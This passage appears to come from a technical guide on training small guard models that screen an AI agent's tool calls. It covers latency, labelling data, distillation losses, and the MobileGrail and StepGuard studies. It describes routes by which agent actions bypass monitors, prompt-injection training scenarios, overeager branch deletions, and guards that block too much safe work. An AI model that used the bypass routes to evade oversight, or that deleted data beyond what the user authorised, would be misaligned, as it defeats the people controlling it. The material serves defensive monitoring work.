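The average delay per action is the time one check takes multiplied by the share of actions that need it. In OpenAI's snapshot of its coding agent, 7.2% of actions left the sandbox and went to review. At that share, a 1.57-second check would add an average of 0.11 seconds per action, and an 8.8-second check would add 0.63 seconds. The agent would still wait the full time at each reviewed action.

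A list of harmless tools that run without review can reduce the share. The result for fixed rules in the household study suggests that looking up an action in such a list takes almost no time. But the same tool can be harmless or dangerous depending on its arguments. For example, `git branch` lists branches, while `git branch -D` followed by a name deletes one. A safe list therefore has to match the form of the whole command. Mou and colleagues treat harmless tools with risky arguments as a separate kind of unsafe call, and a list of tool names would let all of those calls through.

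A sandbox reduces the share further, though the agent can still damage the files it is allowed to change. That damage is acceptable if version control or a backup can restore the files.

Filtering also reduces false blocks. With one dangerous action in a thousand, the screen in the earlier example had a precision of 17%. If a filter passes on only 720 of 10,000 such actions, including all 10 dangerous ones, the screen wrongly blocks about 3 instead of 40, and its precision rises to about 75%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining actions are harder to judge and the screen is likely to wrongly block a larger share of them.

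### Actions that never reach the screen

Some actions take effect without passing through any check. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can affect a computer or network, and shows which routes a control can check from different positions. Its software compares the control's log with a record from the operating system's kernel, the core program that handles file and network operations. It classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented, where "prevented" means something other than the policy check, such as a network filter, blocked it.

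| Position of the control | Routes it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway between the agent and remote tools | 1 | Content of the request |
| The agent software's own permission check | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | File paths and network addresses, but not the task |

An action screen normally runs at the agent software's permission check. The information needed to judge what the user authorised is available there, but the check covers only a third of the routes by which an action can take effect. Five of these routes, including work that continues after the approved call has ended, bypass every combination of controls outside the kernel. In one test with both a permission check and a gateway, every tool call went through a check, but 8 of the 15 test actions took effect without one.

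Most of the table comes from analysis because the tests covered only four of the routes. The kernel figure is also an upper limit. The one kernel-level product that Toyoda and colleagues tested missed 8 of 15 actions, including all 7 tool calls, because it monitored only some kinds of operation.

The student's measured miss rate applies only to the actions that reach it. If 90% of dangerous actions reached a student with a 17% miss rate, about 25% of all dangerous actions would get through. Retraining the student would not help catch the 10% that never reached it. A sandbox can stop some of those. In the tests, a network filter blocked both of the direct connections that the gateway could not check, and the kernel record confirmed that they were blocked.

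### When no verdict arrives in time

A latency budget also needs a rule for checks that exceed it. The agent's software can block the action (as Claude Code does), allow it, or send it to another judge.

Late verdicts are routine. In Uber's load test, the slowest 1% of checks took more than 100 ms once the load reached about 30 requests per second. If 1% of checks expire, most sessions with 200 checks will include at least one that expires, just as most would include a false block if those occurred at the same rate.

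Checks don't expire at random. Long inputs take longer to read, and the agent, or whoever wrote the text it is working on, can affect their length. If actions were allowed whenever their checks expired, a dangerous action could escape screening because its record was long. Assuming random expiry leaves out this risk. Under that assumption, blocking every action whose check expired would raise a false block rate of 0.4% to about 1.4%, while allowing those actions would raise a miss rate of 17% to only about 17.8%.

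Blocking the action when a check times out is the safer default, provided the limit is well above the usual time. If one check in a thousand times out, the rule adds 0.1 percentage points to the false block rate. A single retry will often succeed after a queueing delay, but an input that is too long will probably fail again and should go to the large judge or a person. Both the message to the agent and the log should distinguish "no verdict" from "blocked". Otherwise the agent may abandon a legitimate step, and timeouts could later enter the training data as blocks.

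Inputs can also exceed a fixed size limit. Uber's guard rejects prompts of more than 4,096 tokens without running the model, which affects 2.1% of its traffic. Pal and colleagues report a false block rate below 1% in production, which presumably excludes these rejections. Agent trajectories would reach such a limit far more often. Liu and colleagues use ATBench, a test set of 1,000 recorded agent tasks whose trajectories average about 3,950 tokens before any policy text. To make room, it would be better to remove long tool results than the oldest part of the record, especially if the judge never received those results. The record starts with the user's request, which is often the only evidence of what the user authorised.

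A screen may also fail to respond because it is still loading or has crashed. Before each test, Toyoda and colleagues send the control an action that its policy must deny, and they continue only after it has denied the action and logged the denial. A developer could check a sidecar the same way before the agent starts work and repeat the check during long sessions.

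## Collecting actions and the judge's labels for them

The developer can take actions for the judge to label from logs of the agent's ordinary work, but very few of them are dangerous. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer denied 7 of 10,000 actions. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 would include about two denied actions, and collecting 1,000 denied actions would require sampling about 1.4 million. Sampling only the actions that left the sandbox would reduce that number to about 103,000.

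The few blocks in a log are also poor labels. When dangerous actions are this rare, most of the blocked actions can be harmless, so a student trained on that log could learn what to block mainly from the judge's mistakes.

### Logs, simulations and edited records

Developers can add dangerous actions by simulating tasks or by editing existing trajectories. Each source has a different weakness.

| Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
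|---|---|---|
| Logged actions | Real requests and commands, with harmless work in its true proportion | Few dangerous actions, and the records may contain secrets |
| Simulated tasks | Dangerous actions on demand, with no real damage | Requests and tool results may be unrealistic |
| Edited trajectories | Pairs of examples that differ in only one respect | The developer must know which verdict each change should produce |

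Logs are still the best source of harmless examples because they contain many of them, in users' own words. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines simulation and editing to get dangerous examples. The paper's guard model, also called StepGuard, has 4 billion parameters and is trained on data generated by software called StepGen.

### How StepGen builds a group of examples

StepGen produces examples in groups that share a set of tools. One language model, GLM-5.1, does most of the work.

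1. StepGen picks a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a type of harm, and skips incompatible combinations. It also picks 8 to 15 tools from a pool of about 9,200.
2. GLM-5.1 drafts a scenario and turns it into a structured plan. For each step, the plan lists the tool, its arguments and whether each argument comes from the user, an earlier tool result or the system. The plan must contain exactly one designated unsafe action. Otherwise the model plans again, and StepGen drops the scenario after three failures.
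3. GLM-5.1 simulates the plan step by step, writing the agent's actions and most of the tool results. If the risk comes from a tool result, the simulator puts the harmful content there and leaves the user's message clean.
4. StepGen keeps the history up to the unsafe action and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses to take the risky step. In the other, it recognises the risk and continues the task by a safe route.
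5. StepGen generates a separate, harmless task with the same tools. For 15 sensitive tools, including the command shell and payment services, it also pairs each unsafe call with one that the user authorised.

GLM-5.1 then labels each action as safe or unsafe and writes a structured explanation. Fixed rules check the format and confirm, for example, that arguments attributed to the user appear in the request. GLM-5.1 also scores each group from 0 to 3 on each of six qualities, such as whether the actions stay within the user's request and whether the tool results are plausible. To pass, a group needs at least 14 of the 18 points and no zeros. Borderline groups get one more attempt.

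In a batch of 5,250 groups built around prompt injection, 5,048 passed the fixed rules but only 1,630 (31%) passed both checks. At that rate, a developer would generate about three groups for each one kept. Because GLM-5.1 audits its own output, it may miss errors it tends to make.

The full pool has 10,815 records, of which 73% are safe. Zheng and colleagues drew 7,000 training examples from it, half safe and half unsafe.

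### Which shortcuts the groups remove

A student can learn to rely on a feature that accompanies a label in the training data but doesn't determine the right verdict. If hostile text in the history always came before an unsafe action, the student could learn to block every action that follows such text. The safe continuation prevents this by pairing the same history with a safe action. The refusal is less useful for an action screen, since an agent that refuses proposes no tool call. It is more useful for StepGuard, which also reviews finished trajectories.

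Labels on individual steps stop the student from treating every action in a bad trajectory as bad. When Zheng and colleagues added labels for intermediate steps, average accuracy on three sets of complete trajectories rose from 80.4% to 83.8%.

The harmless task stops the student from judging an action by its tool alone. Adding such tasks raised F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 69.2 to 75.2 on a test set of single steps. Both comparisons kept the number of training examples fixed, so the gains did not come from more data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the continuations that share a history.

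The finished model still relies on these shortcuts to some extent. Of its 307 false alarms, 134 involved harmless uses of sensitive tools and 79 involved suspicious material that the agent had handled safely.

### Applying the method to the branch deletion

A StepGen-style group for the "clean up old branches" case could contain these examples. The last row is an addition to the method, based on Anthropic's rule that general permission to delete branches is not enough.

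| User's message | Proposed action | Label | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean up old branches | `git push origin --delete fix/login spike/cache release-2.3` | block | (the unsafe case) |
| clean up old branches | none, because the agent declines and asks which branches the user meant | none | Treating the whole trajectory as unsafe |
| clean up old branches | `git branch -d spike/cache` (deletes a merged local branch) | allow | Blocking whatever follows a vague request |
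| upload my login fix | `git push origin fix/login` | allow | Blocking every `git push` |
| delete fix/login, spike/cache and release-2.3 on origin | the same deletion as in the first row | allow | Blocking every deletion on the remote |
| You can delete branches | the same deletion as in the first row | block | Treating any mention of deletion as consent |

The continuations in StepGen keep the user's message fixed and change the action, so the student can't learn from them that the same command is right for one user and wrong for another. It can learn this from the last two rows, which keep the command fixed and change the message. A developer copying Anthropic's judge would need many such pairs, because most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent. The branch names and wording should also vary between groups so that the student doesn't memorise them.

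StepGen's own mixture would provide too few training examples of this. Instructions hidden in material the agent reads account for 62.9% of the pool. Every source of risk in the published breakdown is a hostile or unreliable input, whereas nothing in the branch example is hostile. Overstepping the scope of a task is the failure type in 8.2% of records, though.

It is uncertain how much the mixture matters. A version of StepGuard trained on only two sources of risk reached 74.9% accuracy on the other six, close to the 76.8% of a version trained on all eight. But the test set uses much the same risk categories as StepGen, so the tasks may resemble the training data in other ways. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues added 1,000 examples of openly harmful requests, a category with only 239 records in the pool. Accuracy on a test set of such requests rose by 8.3 points. A student may generalise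 between similar risks, but it would be unwise to rely on this for a category the data barely covers.

### How TS-Bench labels single steps

Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench, a collection of labelled tool calls, from four existing datasets of agent tasks. They ran models such as GPT-4o on the tasks to obtain trajectories, reusing recorded ones where they existed. They then labelled each step as safe, controversial or unsafe, and added labels for whether the user's request was harmful and whether the action was connected to a prompt injection.

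| Source and use | Steps | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe | How the authors chose the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAlign, training | 673 | 123 | 237 | 313 | For harmful requests, three models voted between "controversial" and "unsafe" |
| ASB, training | 1,520 | 720 | 469 | 331 | By the type of tool: normal, mild attack tool or aggressive attack tool |
| ASB, test | 5,237 | 2,700 | 1,466 | 1,071 | As above |
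| AgentHarm, test | 731 | 206 | 315 | 210 | Experts marked the harmful tools, and other calls that served a harmful request became "controversial" |
| AgentDojo, test | 1,220 | 868 | none | 352 | Unsafe if the call served an injected task and changed something |

Most of these labels follow from the task and the tool, so nobody has to judge each action separately. But an action counts as safe if the request is harmless and no attack is present, so deleting the three remote branches would count as safe. A student trained only on TS-Bench would therefore learn to allow overeager actions.

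In the ASB steps, a student could also recognise about half of the attack tools without considering the user's request, because their names and descriptions openly reveal a malicious purpose. AgentDojo is a better guide here because its injected tasks use ordinary tools, such as one that sends email. However, Mou and colleagues left out AgentDojo calls that served an injected task but changed nothing, because their effect was ambiguous, and this removed some of the doubtful cases a live screen would face.

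### Selecting about 1,000 examples

Adding data may not help if much of it is redundant. *AgentDoG 1.5* describes guards trained on only about 1,000 examples chosen from a larger pool. The pool comes from a process much like StepGen's, with planning, simulation and automatic checks. The developers first remove some examples of the most common types of risk and keep examples of rare types if the trajectory clearly supports the label. They then score each remaining example by how much it should help the model recognise risk.

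The score depends on gradients, which show how a small change in the model's weights would affect its output. The developers write a set of test prompts $Q$, each with a good answer that identifies the risk and a bad answer that misses or misclassifies it. For each prompt $q$, they calculate the loss gradients $g_q^+$ and $g_q^-$ for the two answers. The weighted average of the differences gives a target direction:

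$$g_{\text{guard}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \pi_q\,(g_q^+ - g_q^-)$$

The weight $\pi_q$ is the share of probability the model already gives to the good answer. A training example $z$ with gradient $g_z$ gets the score $s(z) = g_z \cdot g_{\text{guard}}$. A high score means training on the example should move the model towards the good answers. The developers keep the highest-scoring examples.

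This method has two risks for an action screen. The weights favour prompts that the model already tends to get right, so a confident error about consent would have little effect on the selection. The target also rewards recognising danger, which could favour examples that teach the student to block too much. Adding prompts where the good answer is to allow a dangerous-looking but authorised action would reduce the second risk.

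The results don't show how much the selection itself contributes. *AgentDoG 1.5* compares filtered and unfiltered data, but it uses the finished guard to filter data for training agents rather than the guard itself. A developer with several thousand good examples could train one student on all of them and another on the selected 1,000, then compare their errors.

### Ruling freely or explaining a given label

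A large model can label each action and explain why, or it can receive the correct label and write only the explanation. The student model learns different things from the two methods.

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the safety label and risk category from StepGen and asked it to write the target response. They discarded any response that did not match both. The student therefore copies GPT-5.4's explanations, but its verdicts come from StepGen and ultimately from GLM-5.1. In tests on single steps, the student matched the correct labels slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did.

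*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for moderating text. The teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the safety policy, the text and the correct decision, and writes a rationale that connects them. However, the teacher prompt printed in the paper has no field for the correct decision and leaves the decision to the model, so it is unclear how closely the experiment followed the description.

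ConsisGuard's filter goes further than a check for matching labels. A model scores each example from 1 to 10 on whether the rationale applies the policy correctly ($S_{\text{pg}}$) and on whether the decision follows from the rationale ($S_{\text{de}}$). The combined score is

$$S = \lambda S_{\text{pg}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{de}}$$

and Wang and colleagues keep examples above a threshold that they set on validation data. For a student with 7 billion parameters, average F1 on harmful prompts was 81.6 with the full filter. It fell to 79.9 without the policy score and to 80.9 without the decision score. Removing this stage of training on rationales lowered it to 75.9. Removing a later stage, which adjusts the model's internal activations, lowered it only to 81.1. Most of the benefit thus came from the training examples, although the tests covered text moderation and not agent actions.

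The difference between the filters matters when a wrong rationale reaches the right verdict. For the branch deletion, a teacher told to explain "block" might write that deleting remote branches is never allowed. StepGuard's filter would keep this rationale if the risk category also matched, and the student would learn a false rule. ConsisGuard's policy score should catch the error. It could also expose some wrong labels, because a rationale that applies the policy correctly should not support a wrong label. Both checks depend on the accuracy of the model that does the scoring.

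Giving the teacher the label can also lead it to write claims that the record doesn't support. If the label is "unsafe", the teacher may write that the user meant local branches when the request on record was too vague to tell. The student won't have the label when it screens actions, so it would learn from such claims to state guesses as facts.

If the aim is to copy a particular judge, the judge should choose its own verdicts. Agreement then measures how closely the student copies the judge, and repeated verdicts on the same action can supply soft labels. However, the student also learns the judge's errors. Where those errors are known, it is more useful to give the judge the correct label. If the judge allows the force push after "Clean up the PR", a person can change the verdict to "block" and ask the judge to explain why the user's words did not cover it. The data should record which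 verdicts people have corrected, because the student's verdicts on those actions should differ from the judge's original ones.

### A labelling procedure

The following procedure combines both methods. The vote thresholds are suggestions and should be adjusted to the judge and the cost of review.

1. Separate the test set before labelling anything. Keep every version of one task on the same side, and reserve some tools entirely for testing.
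2. Run the judge five times on each action, keeping its version and policy fixed and matching its inputs to the student's. Don't show it any label from the simulator.
3. Accept the verdict if all five runs agree. If they split 4–1, keep the fraction as a soft label, but send the case to a person if the action could do serious harm.
4. Send every 3–2 split to a person, along with every case where the judge's majority contradicts the simulator's label.
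5. Have people check some unanimous verdicts too, especially "allow" verdicts where the rationale recognises a danger but claims that the user consented.
6. Ask the judge to explain any corrected verdict, then check that the explanation applies the policy and uses only facts in the record.

The thresholds in steps 3 and 4 depend on how often an inconsistent judge produces each split. If the judge blocks an action with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, all five runs agree with probability $p^5 + (1-p)^5$. The table gives the probability of each split.

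| Chance that the judge blocks | All five agree | 4–1 split | 3–2 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 31% | 63% |
| 70% | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| 95% | 77% | 20% | 2% |

Reviewing only 3–2 splits would catch 63% of the cases where the judge is evenly divided, and few of those where it is nearly settled. Reviewing 4–1 splits as well would catch 94% of the evenly divided cases, but also 23% of the nearly settled ones. The extra review makes sense for actions that could destroy data and is probably wasteful for the rest.

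Checking unanimous verdicts can catch errors that the judge makes on every run, and a panel of different models might catch them too. Mou and colleagues used a three-model vote for their AgentAlign labels, and human checks agreed with 90.4% of them. But a panel's majority may differ from the particular judge being copied, so the panel is better used to find cases for review than to replace that judge's verdicts.

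The reviewers should read the policy and the full record the judge received, and two people should rule separately on each doubtful case. If they disagree because the user's intent is unclear, "ask" is the natural label if the system has that verdict. If the system has only two verdicts, the developer could give the case a soft label or leave it out of training. Disputed cases in the test set should stay there, with a note that people disagreed, since removing them all would make the student look better than it is.

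Separating the test set by task matters because thousands of steps can come from very few tasks. Mou and colleagues took 1,520 training steps from three of ASB's ten fields. Each field has five harmless tasks, so those steps come from at most 15 tasks, combined with different attacks. A random split would put nearly identical requests in both the training and test sets. Mou and colleagues avoided this by testing on the other seven fields and on two separate datasets.

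They also measured the similarity between training and test texts, as did Zheng and colleagues, who then removed 186 of the 3,000 training examples because their tool descriptions closely resembled those in the tests. Average accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.9% after retraining, so familiar tools do not seem to have inflated the results.

A similarity check can discard useful examples if the developer also uses it to remove duplicates from the training data. The two branch examples with the same command and different user messages are almost identical as text, but the student learns what counts as consent from seeing both. Each group needs an identifier so that its members stay together and such pairs are not deleted.

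For each action, the test set should store both the judge's verdict and the verdict that reviewers consider correct, so that the developer can measure agreement with the judge and accuracy separately. The test set also needs a random sample of logged actions, because a set in which half the actions are dangerous misrepresents ordinary use.

The same imbalance affects a student's probabilities. Suppose a student trained on equal numbers of safe and dangerous actions gives an action a 90% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of real actions are dangerous, and the training examples within each class resemble real ones, the developer should multiply those odds by 1/99, which gives a corrected probability of about 8%. Without this correction, the student would rate many harmless actions as probably dangerous.

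## Training the small model on verdicts and reasons

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the student's output is from its target. The target can be a single verdict, the judge's probability for each verdict or the judge's written reasons. The judge can also score the student's own answers. Developers often combine these methods and then add reinforcement learning, in which the student generates several answers and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

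### One borderline action under two losses

For each action, the student gives every possible verdict $v$ a probability $q(v)$. If the judge's hard label is $y$, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\log q(y)$$

which approaches zero as the student's probability for $y$ approaches 1. With a soft label, the target is the judge's own probability $p(v)$ for each verdict:

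$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v) = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on how spread out the judge's probabilities are, so training the student can't reduce it. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the judge's, and it is zero only when they are equal.

Suppose the judge rules on the branch deletion ten times and blocks it seven times, while the student gives "block" a probability of 0.4. The majority verdict is "block", so the hard-label loss is $-\ln 0.4$, or 0.92. The soft-label loss is $-0.7\ln 0.4 - 0.3\ln 0.6$, or 0.79. Variation in the judge's verdicts accounts for 0.61 of the soft-label loss, and training can remove only the remaining 0.18.

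Both losses start by raising the student's probability of "block", but they differ once that probability reaches 0.7. The "push" in the table is the target minus the student's probability, which is how strongly one training step moves the student's internal score for "block".

| Student's probability of "block" | Hard-label loss | Push | Soft-label loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.92 | +0.60 | 0.79 | +0.30 |
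| 0.70 | 0.36 | +0.30 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | +0.10 | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.01 | 1.39 | −0.29 |

Training on the hard label keeps moving the student's predicted probability of a block towards 1, while training on the soft label moves it towards 0.7 and corrects it if it goes higher. This matters most for nuanced cases. Under majority labels, the branch deletion gets the same label as an action that the judge blocks every time, so the student isn't trained to be less sure of it. A similar deletion that the judge blocks in four runs out of ten gets the opposite label, "allow". To fit both labels, the student has to separate the two requests by some difference between them, which may be only incidental wording. With soft labels of 0.7 and 0.4, it only has to predict a somewhat higher probability of a block for the first.

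The information is lost when the developer takes the majority vote. If the developer instead keeps all ten runs as separate examples, seven labelled "block" and three labelled "allow", the average hard-label loss is again 0.79 and training again stops at a predicted probability of 0.7 for "block".

A soft label measures how consistent the judge is, not how likely the action is to do harm. If the judge misreads a vague request as consent on every run, the soft label for "block" is 0, and the student learns the error with full confidence.

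### When the judge reveals no probabilities

Training on a teacher's probabilities goes back to Hinton and colleagues in 2015, and training on a teacher's reasons to Hsieh and colleagues, among others, in 2023. The usual teacher is now a large reasoning model that writes long answers, and the strongest of these models are closed. Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* that closed models return text but not the probability of each token. Training methods that need those probabilities therefore can't use closed models as teachers.

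A developer can roughly estimate how likely a judge is to block an action by running the judge on that action several times. If it blocks in seven runs out of ten, its true rate of blocking could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. This imprecision matters less for training, because the errors are as likely to be high as low and average out over thousands of actions. For the same number of judge calls, a developer could therefore label more actions with fewer runs each. Picking out individual doubtful actions for human review needs more runs per action.

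Some models return their output probabilities. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives an example in which a judge scoring on a five-point scale assigned a probability of 62% to a score of 3 and 38% to a score of 4. A developer who recorded only the 3 would lose the 38% assigned to 4.

These probabilities can mislead if the judge reasons before it rules. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that written reasoning concentrates the judge's probability on fewer answers and that this can make its judgments worse. After a judge has written three sentences in favour of blocking, the probability of "block" is close to 1, even if another run would have argued the other way. To measure the judge's doubt, the developer should read the probability before any reasoning or sample several complete runs.

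### Reasons as extra targets

A verdict alone doesn't identify which fact decided the case. "Block" for the branch deletion fits both the rule that agents must never delete anything on a shared remote and the rule that the user must name what the agent deletes. The judge's rationale can show which rule applied. When Wang and colleagues left out the training on rationales, the F1 of ConsisGuard, their text moderation guard, fell by 5.7 points.

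The simplest way to use a rationale is to make it part of the output and apply cross-entropy to every token. But a rationale may have a hundred tokens and the verdict only one, so most of the training goes into reproducing the judge's prose. Zhang and colleagues deal with this in MobileGrail, their screen for phone agents, by averaging the loss over the verdict tokens ($\mathcal{L}_D$) and over everything else ($\mathcal{L}_R$) separately:

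$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D, \qquad \lambda = 0.15$$

MobileGrail's output averages 118 tokens, two of which state its decisions. In a simple average of the loss over all tokens, those two would carry 1.7% of the weight. If $\mathcal{L}_D$ covers both, a $\lambda$ of 0.15 gives them about nine times that weight.

Ishmam and Marino measured a related problem in small models that operate web browsers. They calculated the *perplexity* of each part of a teacher's correction, which is higher when the student model assigns the text a lower probability. The teacher's reasoning had up to ten times the perplexity of the student's own reasoning, while the teacher's actions were much closer to what the student would have done. Low-probability tokens add the most to the training loss, so the action that fixed the mistake accounted for only a few percent of the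 loss.

Their method, WebKD, reduces the surprise in two ways. The teacher reads examples of the student's writing and writes its corrections in the same style. The loss also gives more weight to passages of reasoning that make the right action more likely. On a benchmark of web tasks, students trained this way scored about 5.5 to 10.7 points higher than students trained by imitation of the teacher, reinforcement learning or ordinary teacher edits. Ishmam and Marino didn't test guards, but a developer could ask the judge for reasons in plain, uniform sentences that a small model can easily produce.

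### Letting the judge score the student's own answers

When a student trains only on the judge's text, it practises continuing good reasoning. In use, it has to continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to a passage unlike anything in the training data. *On-policy distillation* avoids this mismatch by having the student write the answer while the judge supplies its probabilities at every token. A common form of the loss is

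$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(\cdot\mid x)} \sum_{l} D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, z_{<l})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, z_{<l})\big)$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ is an answer written by the student and $z_{<l}$ is the part before token $l$. The student learns what the judge would have written next, given the student's own words so far.

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compares on-policy distillation with training on the teacher's text. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned safe behaviour during its initial training, and the student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had not. On-policy distillation passed on more of the teacher's resistance to attacks and kept most of the student's usefulness. Training on the teacher's text could leave the student less resistant than ordinary safety training. However, both models had 1.7 billion parameters and the tests did not involve verdicts on actions,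 so the results may not hold for a small model learning verdicts from a much larger judge.

On-policy distillation is useful when the student writes reasons as well as a verdict. It adds little when the student outputs only a verdict, because the student then writes nothing beforehand and the method amounts to matching the judge's verdict probabilities, much as training on soft labels does.

Even then, giving the verdict before the reason can limit the training. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a guard that works in this order when it checks the plans of agents acting in a physical or simulated environment. If the student answers "allow", it then explains why the plan is safe. The teacher can score that explanation, but the student gets no practice in explaining a block. *PlanGuard* therefore adds a stage that first checks how likely the student is to give the correct verdict. If the student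 already favours that verdict, training reinforces the student's own answer. Otherwise, the student trains on a complete answer from the teacher. The teacher writes that answer without seeing the correct verdict, so its verdict can also be wrong.

On-policy distillation needs the judge's token probabilities, and it usually requires the judge and student to split text into tokens the same way. A developer can meet both conditions by choosing an open judge from the same model family as the student. With a closed judge, the nearest substitute is WebKD's method, where the teacher reads a failed attempt by the student, finds the first mistake and rewrites the answer from there.

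### MobileGrail: distillation followed by reinforcement learning

MobileGrail shows how several of these signals work together. For each tap or text entry that a phone agent proposes, the student receives the user's request, the current screen and up to three earlier steps. It then decides both whether the action would itself commit a violation, such as sending money to the wrong person, and whether to block it. Blocking can be justified before the violation occurs, for example when the agent selects the wrong recipient.

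A few recent steps may not include what the user authorised, so the student also keeps notes. After each step it rewrites two lists, one of what the user has authorised and one of what the user has not, including instructions that came from a web page or message. The notes helped considerably in cases that depended on consent. In the test with 35 pairs of identical actions, the student judged 22 pairs correctly with the notes and 7 without them. Replacing the two lists with a free-form summary gave 18 correct pairs and made the output 60% longer.

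#### Moving the rules into the weights

The training data covers 21,605 steps in 23 phone apps, most of them mock versions of real services. The apps record what each action changes, so Zhang and colleagues could confirm at which step each violation occurred. The teacher, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote the notes, the reasons, both decisions and feedback for the agent. Zhang and colleagues then dropped steps where the teacher's decisions conflicted with the verified labels.

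The teacher's long prompt contains rules for particular apps, explanations of what their buttons do and many worked examples. The student's prompt contains only the general rules about authorisation. The student is trained to reproduce the teacher's decisions without seeing the longer prompt, so it must store the missing knowledge in its weights. Zhang and colleagues call this *context distillation*. It shortens the input that a phone has to process at every step.

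Withholding rules from the student is safer than withholding evidence. The rules are the same in every example, so the student can infer them from enough cases, but it can't infer evidence such as who owns a particular file. However, the developer then has to retrain the student to change a rule.

Nine other apps appeared only in the tests. The final student recognised and blocked 76.0% of violations in test cases with these apps and 76.7% in the others, so it does not seem to rely on memorised app rules. However, it blocked too early more often in the new apps, at 5.9% compared with 3.5%.

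#### What reinforcement learning changed

After distillation, Zhang and colleagues trained the student with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The student writes 8 or 16 answers to the same input, each answer receives a reward, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The rewards depend on the verified labels, so this stage doesn't copy the teacher's errors. The table shows the rewards for the main combinations.

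| What the proposed action does | Judges it unsafe and blocks | Judges it safe but blocks | Judges it safe and allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits a violation | +3 | +1 | −3 |
| Prepares a violation, and blocking is already justified | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Neither | −2 | 0 | +2 |

The results below are for the student with 2 billion parameters. The untrained version received the teacher's full prompt.

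| Model | Violations allowed | Violations judged unsafe and blocked | Violations with a premature block | Harmless tasks with a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the teacher | 3.4% | 95.5% | 13.4% | 7.6% |
| Student before training | 34.1% | 64.5% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| After distillation | 19.0% | 71.4% | 11.0% | 14.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.3% | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% |

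After reinforcement learning, the share of violations the student allowed rose slightly, from 19.0% to 20.3%. The rise from 71.4% to 76.2% came from the student learning to call some violations unsafe that it had already been blocking but calling safe. The clear gain was in timing, since premature blocks fell by half, to a rate below the teacher's.

Reinforcement learning did not reduce false blocks. Zhang and colleagues explain that GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers, and that in 90% of the groups for harmless steps, every answer was "allow". A smaller student with 1.6 billion parameters made more mistakes on harmless steps after distillation, and reinforcement learning reduced its false blocks from 24.3% to 16.2% of tasks. But the share of violations it allowed rose from 22.8% to 30.0%.

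The choice of teacher may have mattered as much as this stage. For the experiment on the student's notes, Zhang and colleagues distilled the same base model from GPT-5.6 Luna. That student allowed 13.4% of violations, compared with 19.0% for the student distilled from Gemini, but it blocked at least one action in 20.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 14.3%. The experiment was not designed to compare teachers, so other settings may have differed. Still, the results suggest that a student copies its teacher's balance between caution and permissiveness.

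Zhang and colleagues also ran the final student as a guard for a phone agent on 110 tasks with planted attacks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because a blocked agent received feedback and could return to the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18 because an attack that the guard interrupts still counts as partial.

#### How it reached 4.7 seconds

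On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite processor, the distilled student initially took a median of 9.3 seconds per step. Reusing earlier computation for the fixed prompt and repeated screenshots cut this to 7.7 seconds. Lowering weight precision from 8 to 4 bits cut it to 5.9 seconds, and training the student to write shorter reasons cut it to 4.7.

For the shorter version, the teacher wrote a separate one-sentence rationale containing only the deciding facts, such as "Next only opens review, but the staged recipient conflicts with the requested recipient." The full rationale also explained what the button does, whether the action is final and how each detail compares with the user's request. The short version reduced the average output from 118 tokens to 73.

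The paper's summary gives both the 76.2% and the 4.7 seconds, but these figures come from different models. The 4.7-second version had no reinforcement learning. It judged 71.4% of violations unsafe and blocked them, and it allowed 19.0%. The model with the higher score writes the long rationale, so it would probably take about 5.9 seconds at 4 bits. Processing the input takes around 2 seconds of that, so even a one-word answer would exceed a budget of a few hundred milliseconds on this phone.

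### StepGuard: correcting a student that blocks too much

The first stage of training left Zheng and colleagues with a different problem, a model that flagged too many safe examples. StepGuard started as a general model that rarely called anything unsafe. They fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples from StepGen, with ordinary cross-entropy on every token of the target response. Afterwards it judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones, so it would have blocked nearly a third of the safe examples.

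The second stage used reinforcement learning on 4,000 more examples. StepGuard wrote eight answers to each example. An answer received a reward of 0.5 for the correct verdict and another 0.5 if it also named the correct type of risk. Answers with the wrong verdict received nothing, and the wording of the reasons didn't affect the reward. This stage therefore concentrates on the verdict, which accounts for only a small share of the loss during fine-tuning.

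In standard GRPO, answer $j$ to example $i$ has an *advantage*

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i + \delta}$$

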